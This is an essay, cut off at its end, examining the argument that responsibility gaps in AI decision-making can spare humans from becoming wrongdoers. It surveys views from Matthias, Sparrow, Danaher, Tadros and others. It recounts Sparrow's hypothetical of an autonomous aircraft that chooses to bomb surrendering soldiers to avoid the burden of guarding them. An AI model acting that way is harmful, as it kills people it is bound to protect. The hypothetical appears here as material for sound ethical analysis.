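# The value of responsibility gaps: the argument of Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring

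## What a responsibility gap is and why most philosophers want to avoid one

The Aarhus University philosophers Mainz, Munch and Bjerring argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, published online February 2023) that there is something good about a machine making a harmful mistake for which no human is responsible. They hold that doing wrong is bad for the person who does it, so handing a decision to a machine can spare people that harm. This counts in favour of using the machine, even where other considerations outweigh it.

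Philosophers call this kind of reason pro tanto, meaning that it has weight but other reasons can outweigh it. A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine does harm and nobody is responsible. Most philosophers who believe such gaps exist want to prevent or close them, and their case is the background to the paper.

### Machines that learn

When an ordinary machine causes harm, it is usually clear whom to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias uses the example to illustrate a general rule that responsibility follows control. People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives in light of them.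 An operating manual therefore has a moral function as well as a practical one. The manufacturer explains in the manual how the machine will behave, and a user who knows this takes over control of the machine and responsibility for it.

The rule already has exceptions. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm in the way, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases common.

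Matthias's reasons are technical. In a conventional program, a programmer wrote every line, so an engineer can inspect the code and trace an error to whoever wrote it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts or rules, so its makers can only give it test inputs and observe the outputs. Reinforcement learning reduces their control further, because the system keeps learning while in use. It learns by trial and error, so the designer has to permit errors. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it.

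Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images of biopsies, intended for places such as poor rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer. They guarded much less against false alarms, where it finds cancer in a healthy patient. A false alarm is not immediately life-threatening, but it can cause great expense and distress, and it is unclear who is responsible for it. The programmers made sure that errors would mostly be of the less dangerous kind, and Matthias thinks nobody could have done better. A doctor could check every result and take responsibility for it, but a place with a doctor to do that would not need the program.

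This case illustrates lost foresight less well than the lift does. The designers knew and accepted that there would be false alarms, but could not know which patients would get one. Matthias replies to such worries that a statistical forecast does not guarantee that any particular error will be avoided, and so does not settle who is responsible. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that AI can produce responsibility gaps but denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators.

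Matthias does not want people to stop using such machines. He argues that traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that engineers can verify, and that most citizens would not accept doing without these services. Moral practice and the law will have to deal with the gap, because blaming people for what they could not control is unjust.

### The surrendering soldiers

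In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) reaches a harsher verdict about weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the machine chose to do this with full knowledge of the situation, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

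The programmers could stand trial instead if they were negligent. But they may have told the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

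The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, since armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for the weapons of his day. But once a weapon really selects its own targets, he thinks it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the result, because the officer's orders influence what happens without determining it.

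The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but according to Sparrow this would be punishment only if the machine suffered, and suffered in such a way that people would feel they had seriously wronged it if it later proved innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would be as grave as the death of a soldier, which is what armies wanted robots to avoid. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain, for the foreseeable future, like child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but cannot themselves be held fully responsible for those decisions.

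Sparrow thinks it matters that nobody answers for the bombing because a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. In his view, killing enemies when nobody can bear that responsibility treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Courts also cannot enforce the laws of war if they can never identify a culprit. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because it is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks requiring a human to approve every strike would help only for a time, because combat is becoming too fast for human approval and an army that waits for it will be at a disadvantage against one that does not.

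### A definition and a test case

Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gave the idea a precise definition, although he rejects the argument about weapons and hesitates to call gaps bad as such. On his account a responsibility gap exists if and only if

1. a "merely minimal agent" does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human person who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it.

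A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for its actions. Requiring such an agent excludes floods and landslides, which also do harm that nobody is responsible for. Organisations, as well as machines, may be agents of this kind. List recalls the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the law never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

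Mainz and colleagues adopt the definition in a slightly looser wording, which comes from List: nobody else is *fully* responsible. The extra word matters for their main case, which they call Decision-Procedure Designer. A government is planning a law under which people of modest means can apply for financial aid. It can employ human officials to decide who is eligible, or it can install an AI system that processes the applications and decides by itself. The officials and the system are about equally accurate and make much the same kinds of mistake. Neither is free of error, so whichever the government chooses, some applicants will go without money they have a right to. (Others will receive money they have no right to, but Mainz and colleagues leave those errors aside, because it is harder to say whom in particular they wrong.)

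They admit that equal accuracy is perhaps unrealistic. A real government would want to know which option makes fewer mistakes, and the answer might well decide the matter. The assumption sets that question aside. About the same number of applicants suffer either way, so the remaining difference is whether some human being is responsible for their suffering.

Suppose the system turns down an applicant who qualifies. It handled the application and decided without anyone's approval, and it cannot bear responsibility, so it plausibly counts as a merely minimal agent. As for the second condition, no official took the decision. Choosing to install the system plausibly makes the government partly responsible. But Mainz and colleagues stipulate that the system is so complex and autonomous that the government could not reasonably have anticipated how it would respond in all circumstances, so by Matthias's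 standard the government is not fully responsible for this refusal. The third condition is the easiest to meet, because an official who had turned down the same applicant would normally have been responsible. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, and Mainz and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they do.

They also distinguish three things that people conflate when they talk about responsibility. In their example, Steve throws a rock and breaks a window. He *is responsible* because his agency is connected to the outcome in the right way. He is also *fit to be held responsible*, meaning that it would be appropriate for others to hold him responsible. (Their explanation of this is nearly circular, since they say he is fit to be held responsible because it is fitting to hold him responsible.) He is *held responsible* when the window's owner demands that he pay for a new one.

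The three coincide in Steve's case, but they don't have to. If nobody had seen him throw the rock, he would still be responsible, but no one would be asking him for money. An employer who wants to be seen to act after a bad decision may fire someone who had nothing to do with it, and that person is held responsible without being responsible. In a responsibility gap, nobody *is* responsible, so typically nobody is fit to be held responsible either, though people may still blame someone.

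### What goes missing when nobody is responsible

Given the government's choice, many people would pick the officials, and Mainz and colleagues grant that this is a very natural reaction. They list four reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for a bad decision. Without that knowledge, nobody can punish the right person, and it is harder to prevent the next mistake. The victim also needs someone to provide redress, in this case the missing money and perhaps something for the months without it. Finally, the victim may want to hear why the mistake happened. Michael Da Silva's survey of the debate, *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), also mentions apologies, which mean little from someone who had no part in the matter.

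Responsibility gaps look worse still if people can create them on purpose. List worries that individuals and companies will pass risky decisions to AI systems to escape liability, then plead that "the algorithm did it". He therefore wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only where structures ensure that the system, or at least its legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what it does.

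List considers an agent fit if it can make moral judgements about its options and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choice. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet these conditions, and he thinks some corporations already do. (Sparrow believes machines will never meet his own conditions, which include the capacity to suffer.) If a system does not meet List's conditions, human representatives would have to take over full responsibility, possibly backed by assets or insurance. So if aid decisions count as high-stakes, the government in Decision-Procedure Designer could still automate them, but someone would have to answer for the refusals. Da Silva (2022) replies to List in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that the demand for moral machines is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking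 an AI system's quality.

Some of the four aims do not strictly require a culpable person. A public fund can compensate the applicant, and engineers can correct a faulty system without blaming anyone. Punishment is harder to replace. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, John Danaher (2016) points out that the law can close a gap in compensation, for instance by making a manufacturer pay whether or not it was at fault. But retribution requires someone who deserves to suffer for the harm because they intended it, or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Robots lack the mental capacities for that. Their makers often won't qualify either, and they are less likely to qualify the more independently the robot acts and the more people helped build it.

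People will still look for someone to blame. Danaher draws on psychological studies by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, which found that people tend to punish in proportion to the wrong and to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. As robots cause more of the harm, this desire to punish will increasingly lack a proper target. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

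A retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, could answer that this is not a problem, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher concedes this, but he worries about what people do when they want to punish someone and cannot find anyone who deserves it. They may scapegoat a programmer or manager. Companies might also make their robots look more human so that the public blames the robot, which would be most troubling when the company deserved the blame. Unlike Sparrow, who objects to autonomous weapons, Danaher does not object to autonomous robots on these grounds, and in 2022 he defended some responsibility gaps himself.

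## The argument that a gap spares people from becoming wrongdoers

The usual complaints about responsibility gaps concern victims and the public, who want redress, an explanation or a culprit. Mainz and colleagues turn to the person who made the mistake. When an official wrongly refuses an applicant, they see two things to regret. The applicant goes without money, and a human being is now responsible for a wrong. With an AI system there would be only the missing money. They do not set their argument out in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

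1. The officials and the AI system would make about equally many errors, and each error wrongs an applicant.
2. If officials decide, some of them will be responsible for these wrongs.
3. Being responsible for a wrong is bad for the person who is responsible.
4. If the AI system decides, nobody will be responsible for its errors.
5. So the government has a pro tanto reason to choose the AI system.

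The conclusion also needs the thought that what is bad for wrongdoers gives other people a reason to prevent it, which retributivists may deny.

Mainz and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the AI system is as accurate as the government's staff. If the system made more mistakes, the government would have to weigh the extra wrongful refusals against the good of sparing its staff from becoming wrongdoers, and they do not say how much weight that good should get. They also assume that responsibility gaps exist and that someone can create one on purpose.

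Munch, Mainz and Bjerring consider one argument that responsibility gaps don't exist. A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink. If we can trace every harmful decision by a machine to someone's earlier choice in this way, there are no gaps. They answer that it would then be puzzling that so many people have accepted that gaps exist. This is weak evidence, but they don't rely on it. They add that if the supposed gaps turn out to be cases of blameless harm, their argument is a reason to welcome blameless harm.

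The drunk driver case also raises a problem for the assumption that a government can create a gap on purpose, though Munch, Mainz and Bjerring do not pursue the comparison. A government that installs the system knows that it will wrongly refuse some people. If it chooses the system partly because nobody will be responsible for those refusals, it looks rather like someone who drinks before driving.

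### Punishment, guilt and the fight between Anna and Dora

Mainz and colleagues think wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer in two ways. One is through its consequences, and they call this derivative badness. An official who wrongs an applicant may lose their job, have to pay compensation, lose friends or feel guilty. Wrongdoing can also benefit the wrongdoer, as when a bank robber gets away with the loot, so the claim is that it often has bad consequences for them, not that it always does.

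Punishment is bad for the person punished, whether or not it is justified. A company may be right to fire an employee for sexual harassment and wrong to fire one for taking a pencil home, but losing the job is bad for both of them. One could object that wrongdoers can be spared this harm without a machine, simply by not punishing them. Mainz and colleagues reply that punishment deters people, communicates blame and perhaps gives wrongdoers what they deserve, so society accepts the harm to them as regrettable. If nobody does wrong, nobody has to suffer that harm.

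A responsibility gap may not provide this benefit, because derivative badness comes mostly from being *held* responsible, and someone can be held responsible even when nobody *is* responsible. If Danaher is right that frustrated people look for scapegoats, a manager might lose her job over the AI system's refusals. She would suffer as much as a guilty official and would not deserve it. Mainz and colleagues agree that it is bad to be held responsible even for something one did not do, but they do not consider that a gap could shift this harm onto an innocent person.

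They also think that being responsible for wrongdoing is non-derivatively bad, meaning bad even if nothing follows from it, and they admit that this claim is much more controversial. Since they cannot point to consequences, they appeal to intuition with a case called Fight. A parent hears that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital with severe injuries. One of them wrongfully attacked the other, who was only defending herself. Nobody knows yet who attacked whom, but CCTV footage should settle it. Suppose their injuries are the same. Mainz and colleagues think that the parent, on her way to the hospital, should hope that Anna was not the attacker.

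An obvious explanation for the parent's hope is that whoever started the fight will be in trouble. To rule this out, Mainz and colleagues change the case so that the footage is corrupted, neither Anna nor Dora can remember the fight, and nobody will ever find out who started it. The parent still seems to have reason to hope that it wasn't Anna, but perhaps she is worried that Anna has a violent streak that will get her into trouble later. To rule that out too, they change the case so that both Anna and Dora die, and only the parent ever finds the forensic evidence showing who attacked whom. Anna's future is no longer at stake, but they think the parent should still hope that Anna was innocent. They conclude that being responsible for wrongdoing can be bad for a person in itself.

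Neither change removes all the consequences. In the version where nobody will ever know, Anna is alive and her character could still cause trouble. In the version where she is dead, her parent finds out and has to live with it. Even if we combine the two, so that Anna and her parent both die and the evidence burns, most parents would probably go on hoping, though it is harder to tell for whose sake. Mainz and colleagues themselves say that the parent has reason to hope for her own sake as well as Anna's, and she may just not want to have raised someone who attacks people.

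### Where the idea comes from

Mainz and colleagues modelled Fight on a case in *Distributing Responsibility* (2020) by the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. Tadros answers the worry that a parent is thinking of her own failure with a case that doesn't involve a parent. In it, you wake from a coma knowing only that you were involved in a serious assault, as the attacker or as the victim. Tadros would much rather have been the victim, as long as the consequences were not awful. In another version, you know that you and someone else attacked a person together and that one of you was under hypnosis. Tadros hopes that he was the hypnotised one. Since both attackers did the same thing, he takes this to show that being responsible for it is what matters. He reports that most people he has asked share these reactions, though he calls this evidence unscientific.

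His main case is about two seven-year-olds, Billy and Bobby. On their first day at a new school, a teacher puts them in the two free seats, one next to Jack and one next to John. The boy next to Jack will become Jack's best friend, and when they are twenty Jack will persuade him to seriously assault Jeff. The boy next to John will never do anything like that. Jeff gets hurt either way, so only Billy and Bobby have anything at stake in the seating.

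Tadros thinks the seat next to Jack is the worse one for three reasons. First, people will impose burdens on the attacker. Second, it will be appropriate to blame him, which he has reason to mind even if nobody blames him. Third, being responsible for the assault is bad for him in itself. Mainz and colleagues leave out the second reason.

Tadros offers a tentative explanation of why responsibility for wrongdoing is bad as such. People have a special moral status because they can reflect on reasons and respond to them. Someone who acts wrongly uses this ability badly, so their conduct conflicts with what gives them their status, and this makes their life less good. Tadros leaves open whether this is a loss of well-being.

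Tadros argues that a society distributes responsibility and can do so unjustly. In the United States in the 1970s, the authorities tended to rehabilitate young white offenders and lock up young black ones. Imprisonment made the young black offenders more likely to commit crimes later. Tadros counts this as part of the injustice, because they had a strong interest in not becoming wrongdoers. He does not discuss machines, but his argument is close to what Mainz and colleagues say about the government's officials.

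Tadros also draws more surprising conclusions. If the teacher could foresee the assault, she ought to assign the seats by flipping a coin. If she could put Billy and Bobby next to each other, so that each committed a lesser wrong and Jeff was no worse off, she ought to do that, because it shares the burden. If she had a ticket for art galleries to give away, she should leave it on the seat next to Jack, to make up for the bad luck of the boy who sits there. Since social decisions shape all wrongdoing, Tadros concludes that justice favours giving *more* resources to wrongdoers than to others, other things being equal. He admits that this is very counterintuitive, and that other things are often not equal, since rewarding wrongdoers would encourage wrongdoing.

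His idea of sharing out responsibility also complicates the claim that nobody is responsible for the AI system's errors, since the government plausibly remains partly responsible. Installing the system might therefore replace many officials, each responsible for a few wrongs, with a few ministers who are slightly responsible for all of them. This is not obviously better. Tadros finds it difficult to say whether one person bearing heavy responsibility is worse than many people each bearing a tiny amount. So Mainz and colleagues would need to show that the AI system reduces the overall badness, but they do not discuss how to add it up.

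### Officials who were misled

A retributivist could agree with all this and still see no reason to spare the officials. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, the government may be allowed to ignore what is bad for them. Mainz and colleagues reply that retributivists only want people to suffer in proportion to what they deserve. If being a wrongdoer is worse for someone than they deserve, the excess still counts. They imagine officials who, "at no fault of their own", have very little or misleading information about the applicants. Such officials deserve little suffering, but it could be very bad for them to be responsible for denying needy people money.

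The officials in this example may not be responsible at all, a problem that Mainz and colleagues do not discuss. Like Matthias, philosophers usually think that responsibility requires awareness as well as control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's ignorance normally excuses him, unless it is his own fault, for instance because he ignored a warning sign above the button. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement that innocent ignorance of the facts excuses people.

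The misled officials are in John's position. They refuse an applicant because, for example, a document gives the wrong income, and they had no way of knowing about the error. Mainz and colleagues excuse the government from full responsibility for the AI system's decisions for much the same reason, since it could not reasonably have anticipated them. If not knowing excuses the government, it should excuse the officials too. But then nobody is responsible for these refusals whichever option the government chooses, and the AI system spares the officials at most undeserved blame and guilt.

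Mainz and colleagues could adopt a thinner notion of responsibility. On the thinnest interpretation, which they mention in a footnote, someone is responsible for an outcome if they caused it. The misled officials would then be responsible for the refusals, because they caused them. But the government also helps to cause the AI system's refusals by installing it, so the gap would probably disappear. This interpretation also fits badly with Tadros's hypnosis case, in which people hope they were the hypnotised attacker even though he too causes harm.

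A slightly careless official would make a better example. Suppose he skips a page of a long application, the applicant loses her home, and journalists hound him out of his job. He deserves some criticism, but not that much, and a retributivist should agree that the excess is bad. This example saves the reply for derivative badness, but it may not work for non-derivative badness. Tadros thinks responsibility comes in degrees, and if a small fault is only slightly bad in itself for the person who commits it, that badness may not exceed what they deserve.

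### From an assault to a clerical error

A similar doubt applies to Fight. Whoever started the fight attacked someone deliberately, and Tadros's cases also involve assault. Mainz and colleagues explain the parent's hope by saying that we should want people not to direct their agency "towards morally vile ends", but an official who misreads a date of birth has no such ends. They say that human errors come from responsible agency, either intentionally or "through recklessness or something similar", but they do not test the intuition on a reckless or careless person.

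Suppose instead that Anna and Dora work at the benefits office. The parent hears that one of them wrongly turned down a family in need, and that nobody will ever know which. If the culprit acted out of spite, the parent will surely hope it was Dora. If the culprit was tired and careless, the parent probably still hopes so, but much less strongly. If the form was misleading and anyone would have made the same mistake, it is hard to see why the parent should mind which of them it was, apart from the distress it might cause Anna.

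Tadros's explanation implies the same ranking. A spiteful official responds badly to the reasons for helping the family. A careless one responds to them inadequately, which is a lesser failure, and an innocently mistaken one may have responded to them well. So Fight gives some support to a claim about carelessness, and little or none to a claim about honest error. The strength of the government's reason to automate depends on how many of its officials' errors are culpable, and how culpable they are. The assumption of equal accuracy does not settle this, because an office of bigoted officials can make the same number of errors as an office of conscientious officials who work with bad forms.

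### Responsibility when nobody ever responds

In the version of Fight where nobody will ever know who started it, no one will ever blame the attacker. Mainz and colleagues' argument still requires that either Anna or Dora is responsible, and that being responsible is bad for her. Some philosophers think responsibility depends more on people's reactions than this suggests.

The dispute goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson drew attention to what he called reactive attitudes, such as the resentment people feel when someone treats them with contempt, and the gratitude they feel for kindness. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), distinguish two views of how these attitudes relate to responsibility. On the response-independent view, a person is responsible because of facts such as what they knew and controlled, and resentment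 is at best a good guide to those facts. On the response-dependent view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, the attitudes and practices of holding people responsible are what make them responsible. (Strawson never put it in those terms himself, as Oimann and Tollon point out.)

Oimann and Tollon do not discuss Mainz and colleagues, but the distinction matters for the claim about non-derivative badness. If Anna were responsible only when someone actually resented her, she would not be responsible in the version where nobody ever finds out, and her parent would have nothing to fear. Few followers of Strawson would go that far. The view would absurdly allow people to make small children responsible simply by starting to blame them. Defenders usually say that the response also has to be fitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, R. Jay Wallace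 finds it hard to make sense of facts about responsibility that are wholly separate from human practices. He thinks that those facts depend on the practices, and that the practices have to be fair.

On a view like this, Anna can be responsible even if nobody finds out, because resentment would be fitting if they did. But this makes it difficult to separate being responsible from being an appropriate target of blame, which Tadros lists as a different reason for minding. He says it is hard to test which of the two explains people's reactions to his cases. Someone who follows Strawson could therefore accept that something bad has happened to Anna, and say it is bad because she now merits resentment.

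The claim that nobody is responsible for the AI system's errors is more vulnerable. Oimann and Tollon looked at seven authors in the debate and found none who combined a response-dependent view with a belief in responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard, whom they classify as response-dependent, argues that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. If people came to hold ministers responsible for what their software decides, and this was fair, the ministers would *be* responsible. The government could then no longer rely on the AI system to keep its members from becoming wrongdoers.

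## Other reasons for welcoming responsibility gaps

Mainz and colleagues know of only one philosopher who welcomed responsibility gaps before they did, John Danaher. In 2016, Danaher worried that robots would leave people with nobody to punish. But in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some decisions are so hard on whoever makes them that it can be better to let a machine decide and hold nobody responsible for the result.

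### Choices that leave something behind

He calls these decisions tragic choices. In a tragic choice, obligations or values conflict, and the person deciding has to sacrifice one of them. For example, a doctor may have the time and resources to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other aged 50. She has a duty to both, so whichever patient she saves, she fails the other.

Some philosophers deny that there are any real dilemmas. They may say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both patients, or that one duty outweighs the other, perhaps because the younger patient has more healthy years ahead. Danaher replies with a comparison from Bernard Williams. If you believe that you got married on a Friday and then find out that it was a Saturday, you drop the first belief. But if you want to spend the summer both in Aruba and at a university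 in New York, you can choose Aruba, enjoy it, and still regret missing New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, in that the overridden duty leaves what philosophers call a moral remainder.

Regret alone doesn't prove much, since people also regret things they couldn't help. So Danaher adds two reasons from the philosopher Lisa Tessman. Values such as freedom and well-being may have no common scale. Each person is also unique, so saving one patient does not make up for failing the other. If this is right, tragic choices are very common. For example, someone who gives money to a deworming charity abroad can't give that money to homeless people nearby. Danaher admits that both reasons are controversial, but he thinks it may be enough that people *seem* to face such conflicts, or can't be sure they don't, because the uncertainty will trouble them anyway. This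 makes his argument easier to accept but more dependent on how people feel.

Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that nothing of value was lost, which he calls illusionism. People who say they care about the climate and keep taking international flights do this. Illusionism is comfortable and saves them from endless doubt, but it only works as long as they don't examine it closely. They can also make the choice and live with it, which he calls responsibilisation. This builds moral character, but other people may punish a doctor who had to choose between two patients merely because they would have saved the other one. Finally, they can delegate, as when two farmers who disagree about a fair way to divide a field ask an arbitrator to do it. This frees the farmers of the problem but gives it to the arbitrator, and people who always delegate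 may lose the ability to judge for themselves.

### Handing the burden to a machine

A machine can take over a tragic choice without suffering from it, so delegation becomes less burdensome. Danaher thinks this works only if people accept a responsibility gap rather than look for a human to hold responsible. Much of the benefit comes before anything has gone wrong, because nobody expects a human to take on the choice.

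Danaher illustrates the harm of delegating to humans with Facebook's content moderators, who suffer from viewing traumatising material so that everyone else is spared it. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for the online journal Jotwell, extends the example to drone operators and people who review police body camera footage, although she expects to go on arguing for closing such gaps. But the example does not support Danaher very well, because moderators suffer largely from what they have to look at. If software reviewed the posts instead, and Facebook took full responsibility for the software's mistakes, the moderators would be just as well off and there would be no responsibility gap.

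Hospital funding is a better example. Managers have to divide money between treatments for different illnesses, and any division leaves some patients worse off. Danaher thinks a machine could weigh the patients' claims using more data than a human can handle. Drawing lots would also spare managers the choice, but most people would want the claims weighed.

He limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. He thinks people should still make enough hard choices themselves to stay good at it. Since companies might call a choice tragic to avoid blame, they should have to justify the delegation openly and in advance. If the system causes serious harm that nobody expected, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims.

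The drawbacks of delegation on this list mainly affect the people who make the decisions. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers the people they decide about. She argues that patients and defendants are owed a human being who appreciates what the decision means for their lives, even if an AI system would have reached the same decision. If she is right, some of the burden that Danaher wants to lift from doctors is one that they owe it to their patients to bear.

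Danaher also considers whether machines could make tragic choices harder to bear. Some US states have used a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In the debate that followed, researchers showed that no system can satisfy every plausible standard of fairness at once. A judge can be vague about which standard she is sacrificing, but a programmer has to make the choice explicit. Danaher replies that engineers can also build systems that combine the standards without revealing how, and that this may sometimes be better. This reply is hard to reconcile with his own demand that people be confident the system weighs the competing values properly, and it looks a lot like illusionism.

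Another objection, from Ezio Di Nucci, is that the hospital managers would be responsible if they divided the money themselves, so they remain responsible if they let a machine do it. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be. He adds that there arguably should be no responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice even when a human makes it. This second answer is awkward because, on Himmelreich's definition, there is a responsibility gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If the managers would not have been responsible, the machine does not create a gap but merely stops people from blaming them unfairly.

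### Two racists in human resources

Mainz and colleagues say that their argument is broader than Danaher's because it does not require a dilemma or depend on anyone feeling bad. They illustrate both points with a case called Co-Workers. Smith and Jones screen job applications for a large company, and they consistently reject black applicants because of their skin colour. Smith enjoys it, while Jones stopped caring years ago and does it out of habit. For some reason the company cannot replace them with other people. Mainz and colleagues think it would be good to replace them with an AI system, even if this created a responsibility gap.

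Danaher can agree that this would be good for the applicants and the company. But he cannot say that it relieves Smith and Jones of a hard or distressing choice, because they only have to stop being racist and they feel no distress. Mainz and colleagues can say that it would be good for Smith and Jones themselves, who might otherwise be found out and punished. Even if that never happened, their lives would go better "from an objective point of view" if they were not wrongdoers.

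This last claim is true only if something can be bad for a person who doesn't mind it. Hedonists would disagree, because they think that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. They would say that, if nobody finds out, Smith loses a source of pleasure when the machine takes over and Jones is unaffected.

Mainz and colleagues are right that Danaher's argument needs a tragic choice, or at least an apparent one. They are less fair to him about distress. They say he deals "primarily" with psychological burdens, and he does write a lot about guilt and regret, but he speaks throughout of psychological *and moral* costs. Suppose the doctor is cold and by the next morning has forgotten the patient she let die. She has still failed in a duty to him, and his family may still blame her for a choice that had no right answer. Danaher therefore has some reason to spare her the choice even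 though it doesn't trouble her. But he does not explain why a moral cost that she never feels is bad *for her*. Mainz and colleagues do offer an explanation, but it concerns people who are rightly responsible for a wrong, whereas Danaher thinks it is often unfair to hold anyone responsible for a tragic choice.

Co-Workers also makes responsibility gaps look better than they are. Most readers will assume that the AI system is not racist and that black applicants will finally get interviews, which is by far the best reason to install it. But a system that never wrongly rejected anyone would not create a gap, because a gap requires a harmful outcome. If the system instead learned from Smith and Jones's past decisions and rejected exactly the same applicants, there would be a gap, but the applicants would gain nothing. Mainz and colleagues could still say that there is *some* reason to install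 the system, for the sake of Smith and Jones, but it would no longer be obvious that anyone should want it.

A more basic objection, which Mainz and colleagues do not discuss, is that Smith and Jones benefit because they stop rejecting people. Replacing them with a fair-minded recruiter would help them just as much as replacing them with an AI system, and so would moving them to a department where they make no decisions about anyone. The case rules out human replacements, and without that assumption it gives no reason to prefer the AI system for Smith and Jones's sake. The value seems to lie in the absence of their wrongdoing, and a responsibility gap is only one way to achieve that.

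Mainz and colleagues could answer that the new recruiter will sometimes be careless, and will then be a wrongdoer too, though a much lesser one. If the company has to screen applications and every human screener will occasionally be at fault, only a machine can ensure that nobody is. This is a good answer, and it fits the government's choice between officials and an AI system better than it fits Co-Workers. Even so, a gap consists of a harm and the absence of anyone responsible for it, and only the absence is good. Training officials to be more careful would also reduce wrongdoing, and it would help the applicants as well.

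### Doing without blame

Someone might also be untroubled by responsibility gaps because they think responsibility is less valuable than most people suppose. Gogoshin takes this view in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024). She assumes that AI systems create gaps, but denies that gaps are unique to AI or that they threaten what people should care about. In a footnote, she calls the paper by Mainz and colleagues and Danaher's 2022 paper "rare exceptions" in a debate where others take for granted that moral responsibility is vital to a meaningful life and a functioning society.

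According to Gogoshin, blame and praise are mainly meant to make people behave better and to get wrongdoers to repair the harm they have done, but they often fail at both. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine and never learn to care about the people he could hit. Blame can make it harder for people with addictions to change. Many offenders are too poor or too excluded to make amends, and then they get blamed for that as well. Praise can weaken the motivation to do the right thing for its own sake.

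Her main examples of an alternative come from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early days, managers blamed individual workers for mistakes on the assembly line and fired them. Workers hid their mistakes, small problems grew into big ones, and the cars were bad. Later the company treated each reported mistake as useful information about the production process and became known for quality. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell dramatically after a similar change. These examples show that an organisation can do well with less blame, but not how much of the improvement came from dropping blame, because Toyota also began listening to its workers and looking for the deeper causes of problems. They also don't show that the same approach would work for someone like Smith, who isn't making mistakes.

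Gogoshin proposes that everyone with a legitimate stake in an AI system should have to agree to its use beforehand, knowing what it does and how often it goes wrong. They would then deal with its errors together and use them to improve the system. She accepts that victims may not get the satisfaction of holding someone responsible, but points out that they often don't get it from human wrongdoers either.

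Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, proposes that someone should fill a gap by taking responsibility if, among other conditions, doing so is the only way to achieve one of the purposes of responsibility, such as compensation or an apology. If Gogoshin is right that there is usually another way, few gaps will meet this condition.

Gogoshin's footnote citing Mainz and colleagues is a little odd, because they never say that society could do without responsibility, and they list several reasons for wanting to know who is responsible. Their argument even needs responsibility to be a very serious matter, since being responsible for a wrong is supposed to damage a person's life even if nobody ever reacts to it. Gogoshin borrows her criticisms from philosophers who doubt that anyone truly deserves blame, though she does not commit herself to their theory. Someone who did accept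 it would have little reason to believe that being responsible is non-derivatively bad. That would leave the harm done by blame and punishment, which an employer can reduce by treating mistakes differently, without buying a machine.

### A mistake that nobody discovers

Suppose a careless official refuses aid to a family that qualifies for it. The family doesn't appeal, and the official never learns of the mistake.

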